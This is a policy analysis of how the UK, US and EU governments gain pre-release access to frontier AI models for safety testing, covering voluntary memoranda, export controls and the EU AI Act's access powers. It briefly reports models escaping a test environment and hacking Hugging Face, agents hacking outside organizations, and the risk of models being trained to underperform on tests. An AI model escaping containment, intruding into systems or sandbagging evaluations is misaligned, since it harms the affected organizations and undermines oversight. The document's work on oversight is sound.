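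The American center has no comparable machine and mostly rents what it needs. Part of the money came from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. TMF's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* records a $10 million investment in NIST's AI testing, of which NIST had committed about $6.2 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* spreads that loan over two years, which puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million instead of $10 million. The loan can't support testing for long, because NIST has to pay it back.

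The Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories could help because they have some of the US government's largest computers. DOE makes some of its AI testbeds available to other federal agencies through joint research. In July 2026 it also announced Stormbreaker, a system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for testing language models and AI agents in simulated power systems (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions CAISI. Permission to apply for joint research is much less useful than AISI's priority, especially to testers who have a week or two before a release.

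*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would give an enlarged center its own high-security computers. It estimates set-up costs of $155–275 million, plus $67–155 million a year to run the center. That is a lot to spend if the government only wants to query models, because tokens cost so little. The spending makes more sense for classified tests, or if developers agreed to put their model weights on the government's machines.

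### When the tested company supplies the compute

A developer that keeps its weights to itself controls how much testers can run as well as which model they see. Testers can make many attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt have to run in order. If the developer limits simultaneous requests, a one-week test can take several weeks, or the testers may have to drop the longest tasks. The developer may set such a limit simply because it wants the processors for its paying customers.

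A tight token limit also tends to make the model look safer. If the model fails because it runs out of tokens, a careless reader may conclude that it lacks the ability, and the developer has little reason to correct the mistake. The simplest remedy is to publish the token limit, the number of attempts, and a graph of how the score rose with the budget. If the score was still rising when the test ended, readers can see that it is only a lower bound. AISI already recommends reporting results this way.

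Free tokens create a separate problem, because CAISSI would be accepting a gift from a company it is supposed to judge. For a test worth $1 million at list prices, the gift would equal a tenth of the center's annual allocation. At the prices AISI has paid, the center could afford most of its own tokens, and it should probably buy them to avoid owing the developer a favor. Paying would remove only the financial part of the dependence, since the developer could still log the tests or withdraw the model.

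### Compute without a frontier model

A government with plenty of compute but no access to the best models can partly make up for it by running weaker models for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a stronger one needs roughly 25 times as much compute at test time to match it. An institute could therefore run an open-weight model with an enormous amount of compute to get an early idea of what later models will do cheaply.

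This works worst on the tasks that worry governments most. MIRI finds that larger models gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Someone with only Kimi K3 would have learned that the attack was possible, but not how reliably the best models could carry it out.

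Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, argues that Britain needs its own AI compute because companies have started switching off overseas access to major commercial models without warning. Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer would keep working if that happened, but more computing power would not let Britain examine a model that an American company withheld.

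## What the voluntary agreements say, and what happened when access was withheld

Britain and the United States get access to unreleased models through voluntary memoranda, which do not legally require developers to provide it. Britain has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American center has agreements with the same three companies and with Microsoft and xAI, but NIST has published only press releases describing them, not the texts.

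| Agreement | What the developer offers | Binding in law | Duration | Who may publish results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI | No | No end date | No terms |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible research and information sharing with AISI | No | No end date | No terms |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI | No | 36 months | No terms |
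| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | No | Text not public | Text not public |
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, renegotiated by May 2026 | Tests before and after release, research | Text not public | Text not public | Text not public |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Tests before and after release, research | Text not public | Text not public | Text not public |

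### The British memoranda

Little of the British documents is about testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, mostly wanted help bringing AI into public services, science and business. For example, Google DeepMind will try to build a version of its Gemini model based on the national curriculum for England, and OpenAI will help look for ways to build more AI infrastructure.

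DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one sentence on AISI, in which the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic doesn't promise to hand over any model, before or after release.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is weaker still. Work with AISI "may include" a new program for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. When OpenAI announced the deal, it described the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore", which would be hard to break.

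Google DeepMind went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which says the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information on subjects such as signs that AI progress is accelerating. That information could turn out to be as valuable as the models, since METR spent eleven weeks studying the subject with Anthropic's help. The memorandum doesn't define "priority", which could mean access months before release or only being among the first to get access afterward. It also has no terms on safeguards, fine-tuning or how long a test may last. In a blog post published the same day, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) added that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and publish joint reports.

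All three documents are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. None has a notice period or a procedure for leaving early, and a company has little need for one because it can stop cooperating at any time without legally breaching the memorandum. The memoranda also don't establish whether AISI may publish findings that embarrass a company, or whether the company may see a draft or block publication.

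AISI may well have other agreements that settle these points. Each memorandum leaves room for separate binding ones, and a company would be reckless to hand over an unprotected model without at least a confidentiality contract. AISI has also received far more than the public texts promise. OpenAI agreed to its cautious memorandum in July 2025, during a period when its engineers were meeting AISI about once a week and giving it helpful-only models. The memoranda are therefore a poor guide to how willing parties cooperate. Their wording becomes important only when a company no longer wants to cooperate, and they contain very little that AISI could cite to keep its access.

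### The American agreements

From the outside, the American terms look stronger. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The announcement does not define "major" or specify how long before release access begins. The lack of a specified period is a real gap, because a company could comply by providing the model the night before release.

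By May 2026 the Trump administration had renegotiated both agreements. NIST said the new versions reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the two partnerships "ongoing" and confirmed that their memoranda had been updated.

Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders can compare only the announcements. The 2024 announcement is about safety and mentions Britain, while the 2026 one is about national security and international competition in AI and does not mention Britain. This difference may mean nothing, since a press release is weak evidence of what an agreement contains, but it would fit with what happened to British testers four months later.

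Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on similar terms in May 2026. CAISI may test their models before and after release and do research with them. One stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so under the agreements as announced, CAISI can recommend a fix but not require one.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On the day of that announcement, the White House was also considering a more formal role in reviewing new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see each new model first, without the power to block its release. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a similar approach.

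Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a system with these steps:

1. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
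3. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier than the public release, the date several news reports use. Under the order, the government would have had access to Mythos Preview before the security teams in Project Glasswing did. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) relays reports that the period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it. In AISI's 2024 plan, a full set of tests could take more than a month, so even 30 days might be too short for one.

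The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a biological virus would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The order also gives NIST a small role. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. Section 3 does not mention CAISI. Most of the practical knowledge from these tests may therefore build up inside the NSA, where secrecy rules will keep it from almost everyone who drafts standards.

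Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes the government to require a license, a permit or advance clearance for a new model. This limit applies only to section 3. Officials can still use other powers to stop a release, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was due at the beginning of August. On August 4, officials showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration told them it would not publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

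Companies had a more practical complaint. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some feared that developers who had not been at the briefing would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. The reviews depend on developers choosing to take part, so it makes little sense to ask them to join without letting them read the terms.

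CBS News reported that the administration finalized the framework in August and still had not published it as of September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. That autumn, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, wrote to the nonprofit and declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

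There are decent reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If the exact test tasks were public, developers could train their models to look weak on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to the procedural terms, such as how long a test lasts, who may see the results and what happens if a company drops out. Britain has published procedural terms, though with little detail, without any obvious harm.

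### The promises around Bletchley

Complaints about late access began soon after the institutes were founded. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, governments and companies agreed in more general terms that both had a role in testing new models before and after release.

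In spring 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let AISI test them first. Anthropic had released new models in March without a British test, though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working on one.

The companies made these decisions themselves, and AISI lost the chance to examine much of that generation of models before the public had them. The delay lasted months. Anthropic gave AISI a model before release in June 2024, and OpenAI did so later that year. AISI lost less with Meta, which published its models' weights, so testers could download them on the day of release.

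Whether anyone broke a promise is less clear, because Sunak had described the commitment more firmly than the summit's joint statement, which named no models and set no dates. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. That is a weak argument against testing by AISI, which had just agreed to test models jointly with the Americans, though it would be a strong one against a dozen separate national tests.

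### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A similar dispute followed Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google called the release experimental and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In an August open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Those commitments included being open about how outsiders such as governments take part in safety tests.

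Time magazine reported that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 only after its release. Google answered that its models, including this one, undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI. Both statements can be true, since Google's answer would cover a test done in April, after the release. Google decided the timing, and AISI lost the chance to report problems before people started using the model. It is not publicly known how many days or weeks AISI waited.

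Google called the model "experimental" and treated its real release as still to come. But people outside the company could already use it, so any harm it could do was already possible. An agreement that promises access before release needs to define "release", and none of the published memoranda does.

Four months after the letter, Google DeepMind signed the memorandum with the "priority technical access" clause. In their post on the new partnership, Isaac and Larter don't mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they describe testing with AISI as continuous since November 2023. The clause may be a response to the criticism, but the company has not presented it as one.

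### Release limits in June and July 2026

The most drastic loss of access began with a US government decision. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as its restricted Mythos models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Commerce Department issued a directive three days later, after a dispute about a jailbreak that officials thought adversaries could exploit. The directive placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, the rules on which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, and barred Anthropic from giving the models to any foreign national.

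Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the disputed technique was asking the model to read a program's code and find its flaws. Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same and that defenders used the technique every day. It also said that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard across the industry.

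Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The following Monday, Anthropic executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined part of the meeting remotely from the G7 summit in France. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the talks ended with the restrictions still in place. Access returned after weeks of negotiation and after Anthropic did some work on the models' security.

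British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. The effect on AISI's testers is less clear. The directive made no exception for friendly governments, so the testers presumably lost access too and would have had to stop any tests in progress. AISI later published an investigation of how Mythos 5 had behaved in one of its tests, so it had access to that model at some point.

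Later in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company did not want this to become the long-term arrangement. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and it came on July 9.

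The delay gave American government testers more time with GPT-5.6 before its public release. An allied institute's chances of early access depended on whether the US government approved it as a partner, and everyone else had to wait.

In July, CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need ongoing government approval for the organizations that got early access to their strongest cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary. The executive order already provides for the government and developers to choose these organizations together, which is close to what CNBC described. After what happened to Anthropic in June, few companies would have wanted to risk refusing.

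Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The European Union had just joined an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting Europe's access to the models those chains help produce.

### The September request and its reversal

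In September 2026 the US government directed a request specifically at AISI, the British institute. Early signs came with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give to AISI. The company said only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible.

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the companies were American and that Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To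 Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to protect US systems before partners received the models.

A year earlier, the two governments had signed a technology agreement, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*. They agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, with goals that included better understanding "the most advanced model capabilities". The agreement evidently did not guarantee that the two institutes would have access to the same models at the same time.

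*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. Claude Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's second model in a month that AISI had been unable to test before release. Politico's reporting suggested that Anthropic had complied with the request. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response is less certain.

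The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that American developers could now share unreleased models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. However, neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to Reuters. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes.

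Butcher describes the original decision as an order, but most accounts call it a request. If they are right, Anthropic could lawfully have refused in September, so the decision to withhold access was partly its own. In June, by contrast, the company faced a legal directive.

The request was public knowledge for 17 days, too short a time for a tester's expertise to decay much. Using AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months in the formula for how far an expert falls behind, a tester who went 17 days without new models would be off by about 9%. Even if Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from September 1, about six weeks before the reversal, the error would have reached only about 21%. AISI could presumably also use the public versions of the models launched on September 22.

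Without pre-release access, AISI could not warn the companies about weak safeguards before the launch, and it could not test Mythos 5.1 at all because the model was not on sale in Britain. Its staff also learned that a White House office could interrupt their work with a request to two companies, which makes it harder to recruit and to plan tests that take months to prepare. The reversal gave AISI permission again but no right to access, so the companies still decide what it gets.

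### The case for keeping access voluntary

The simplest argument for voluntary agreements is that they take effect quickly. Both governments tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, which came less than two months after the company signed with the American institute in August 2024. Laws take much longer, and Congress has not yet passed one authorizing the American center.

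Another argument is that companies speak more openly to a voluntary partner than to a regulator, because engineers who expect a fine will talk through lawyers. The safeguard tests of 2025, which NIST credits with concrete security improvements, are good evidence that companies can be candid when they cooperate voluntarily, but weaker evidence that a legal duty would make them less candid. American bank supervisors have legal powers to examine banks, and they still place staff inside the largest ones to talk to employees every day.

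Flexibility is probably the best argument for voluntary agreements. NIST drafted its agreements to leave room for fast changes in AI, and since 2024 the tests have gone from multiple-choice questions about biology to simulated attacks with 100 million tokens per attempt. A 2024 law that specified the access testers needed would already be out of date. But flexible terms also make it as easy for a company to give less access as to give more.

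Critics reply that the agreements fail when they are most needed. A developer that is under pressure to launch or expects a bad result has the strongest reason to delay access, and it faces no penalty for delaying. AISI can complain publicly, but it then risks losing access to the developer's next model. The two company-led episodes were fairly mild, and in both the developer was giving AISI more access within the year. That record is encouraging, but it comes from a period when the companies wanted governments' goodwill and had little to lose from the findings.

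Voluntary terms also offer companies less protection than they might expect. Chatham House reports that on June 5, 2026, a national security directive told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. When an official asks for a favor, a developer that hopes to sell to the government therefore has to consider the risk of losing contracts as well as the text of a memorandum. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Semafor that the secret framework amounted to "de facto licensing". Thierer worries about government overreach, while safety advocates mostly worry about weak oversight, but both have a reason to want written public rules.

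On September 29, five days after Politico's report, the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps. Each company will set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that making these steps law over time might make sense. The auditor would not replace AISI, because it would check a company's controls and might never test a model itself. None of the listed steps gives government testers access to a model.

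### When a company withdraws, and when another government does

Britain's problems with access have had two different causes, which need different remedies. One is that the developer decided when AISI would get a model, as happened after Bletchley and with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A memorandum with better terms could help with that. It could define release, set a minimum number of days for testing, require written reasons for any refusal and let AISI announce refusals. These terms could be useful without being legally binding, because breaking a clear promise would embarrass the company. Legislation could go further and require companies to give access.

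In June and September 2026, the US government caused the problem, so stronger terms between Britain and Anthropic would have helped much less. Anthropic could not have honoured a British contract without breaking American export controls. Even if a British law had required access, the company would have had to choose between the two governments, and most of its offices, staff and computers are in the United States.

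It is harder to say whether a firm British commitment would have helped in September. Because the White House apparently made only a request, a commitment might have given Anthropic a polite reason to refuse, but it might also have provoked a formal order. If the Telegraph is right about Narayan's lobbying, diplomacy worked, and a lasting version of that remedy would be an agreement between the governments. The US government could, for example, let AISI test covered models during the same 30 days as the American agencies, instead of afterward with other partners.

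American testers lost no comparable access in 2026. Their own government imposed the limits, and the June order was designed to let that government see the strongest models first. The main risk for the American center is that a developer will stop granting access. AISI faces the same risk, and it also depends on US government decisions, which it can influence only through requests.

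## Legal rights of access in the EU, and proposals in Britain and the United States

The European Union has a legal right to demand a frontier model for testing, which neither AISI nor CAISI has. The right comes from the AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act says carry "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

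### How Article 92 works

The right of access is in Article 92 of the Act. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, a case would usually go like this:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.
2. If the information is not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, the AI Office may evaluate the model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.
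3. The Commission sends a request for access that states its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fine for refusing.
4. The Commission's staff test the model, or independent experts do it for them.

The AI Office can seek access without first finding a developer's paperwork unsatisfactory if it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a formal alert from its panel of scientific advisers. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that fails to give access, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

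Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplied the details in July. The Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the servers that host the model, and for everything the developer's employees can use. That is more than any developer is known to have given a government tester voluntarily.

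The regulation also deals with two weaknesses of tests on a developer's own servers. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the tests, and it can set a minimum speed for the model's answers.

The rules on independent experts may cause more trouble. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few organizations know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned by working with developers. The Commission only has to take the contracts into account, so it could still appoint such an organization, but the developer can object.

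### The Code of Practice

Article 92 covers tests that the Commission orders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds terms for outside evaluators whom developers bring in. Signing is voluntary, and developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

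Under the code's safety chapter, independent evaluators should normally test a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to the developer's own staff. They should get suitable versions of the model, information, compute and enough time, with 20 business days as a guide, at least twice as long as a standard test in AISI's 2024 plan. After release, the developer should give some independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the reasoning text of both.

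Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. While evaluators are scarce, developers could often use the second exemption. Developers also choose the evaluators, so the code probably builds more expertise in private testing firms than in the AI Office.

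### Unreleased models and internal use

The Commission's power is clearest once a model is on the European market. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Developers must still notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to a Commission answer to a question about enforcement. The AI Office may therefore hear about a model months before its launch without a clear right to test it.

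Lawyers disagree more about models that a company uses only internally. *All Governances Papers*, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system to its own staff, or once anyone in the EU uses the output of a system running abroad. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could cite that recital if it used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research. The argument would be harder to make if the model also wrote code for the company's products.

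The July regulation gives the Commission one way to act before a release. In an emergency, it can order a developer not to put a model on the market if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. This could stop a dangerous launch, but it does not let the AI Office routinely test every new model.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question the incident may settle. If the Act doesn't, the AI Office has little power over some of the most worrying things a model can do before its release.

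### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law the EU adopted earlier that summer, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Not every developer received one, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that officials had already been in close contact with some companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

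In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, adds that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, so it sent both companies requests about agents that had hacked outside organizations. If the new answers are also insufficient, the AI Office can demand access to the models.

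By early December the Commission had not announced any such demand. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies and might open them that month or in January. The AI Office still prefers informal talks about compliance, which it calls "a first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Europe's system is therefore still mostly cooperative, though companies now know that refusing could lead to formal action.

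### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU AI Act Newsletter pointed out that AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. European officials were still asking for the model a month later. On May 11 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). IAPP reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters the Commission would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

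In June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA was then cut off by the American export order that also interrupted British access. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to Mythos and some other frontier models.

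On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. There is no public sign that the AI Office examined Mythos Preview. A few approved partners had had access to Mythos 5 since June, so ENISA was about three months behind. At AISI's February doubling rate, an expert three months behind underestimates the best models by a factor of about 1.6.

The legal right could not be enforced until August, so this was not a fair test of it. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date. But in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure made any difference. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5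 before it had any duty to, and ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's September release. The willingness of the companies and of Washington seems to explain more of the timing than European law does.

Even with the power in force, ENISA had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported. Anthropic had limited that version to American organizations, so the company could argue that the model was never on the European market. This is a serious weakness in the EU's approach, because the models developers restrict most tightly are often the ones governments most want to test.

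### Staff and computers at the AI Office

A right to a model's weights is of little use without staff who can analyse them. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people, perhaps because it counted differently or at a different date. On either figure, the AI Office has less than half as many technical specialists as AISI.

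The two bodies also compete for the same people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the AI Office's staff had left for AISI that year. AISI had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

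The Commission has tried to fill the gap with outsiders. It appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, announced in ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and later a lead scientific adviser for testing. It also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including evaluating AI agents. These experts can be very good, but much of the practical skill will leave with the contractors unless Commission staff work alongside them.

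Compute is a smaller problem for the AI Office, at least with closed models, because the office can require the developer to run the model fast enough for a proper test. It still needs processors for open-weight models and training experiments. The EU helps fund some of Europe's largest supercomputers, but the July regulation doesn't reserve any time on them for the AI Office.

### Britain's missing bill

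Britain has roughly the opposite problem. Its institute is experienced but has no legal right of access to models. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers. The government then postponed the bill. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

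Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, has defended a different approach in Parliament. Narayan has argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it, so that the medicines regulator, for instance, deals with AI in medical devices. This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software but helps less with an unreleased frontier model, because no existing regulator is responsible for testing one. Narayan's view is not strictly incompatible with Kyle's plan, since leaving most AI to existing regulators still allows a narrow law on frontier developers.

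A legal right of access would probably be more useful to AISI than it has been to the AI Office so far, because AISI already has the staff and the tests. Parliament could give enforcement to another body and leave AISI to test, to keep companies from becoming more guarded with AISI. A harder problem is that Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked the law could more easily delay or skip a British launch.

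### Bills in Congress

Bills to give the American center a legal basis are often confused with bills to make developers submit to testing. None of these had become law by early December 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill on the center | Write the center into law and authorize its funding | A House committee advanced it in June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Require developers to take part in federal testing before they deploy an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
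| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to be able to slow them or shut them down | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

Obernolte's bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or change its purpose, which would be useful because the center has already been renamed twice. Congress would still have to approve its funding every year, and giving the center a legal basis would not oblige any company to hand over a model. Committee approval is also a weak sign that the bill will become law, since House and Senate committees both approved similar bills in 2024 and neither was enacted.

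Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stronger bill. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that the energy secretary could update. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data, weights and other details on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testing would take place at the department, which has the secure computers and weapons experts, so the bill would not directly give CAISI any new access.

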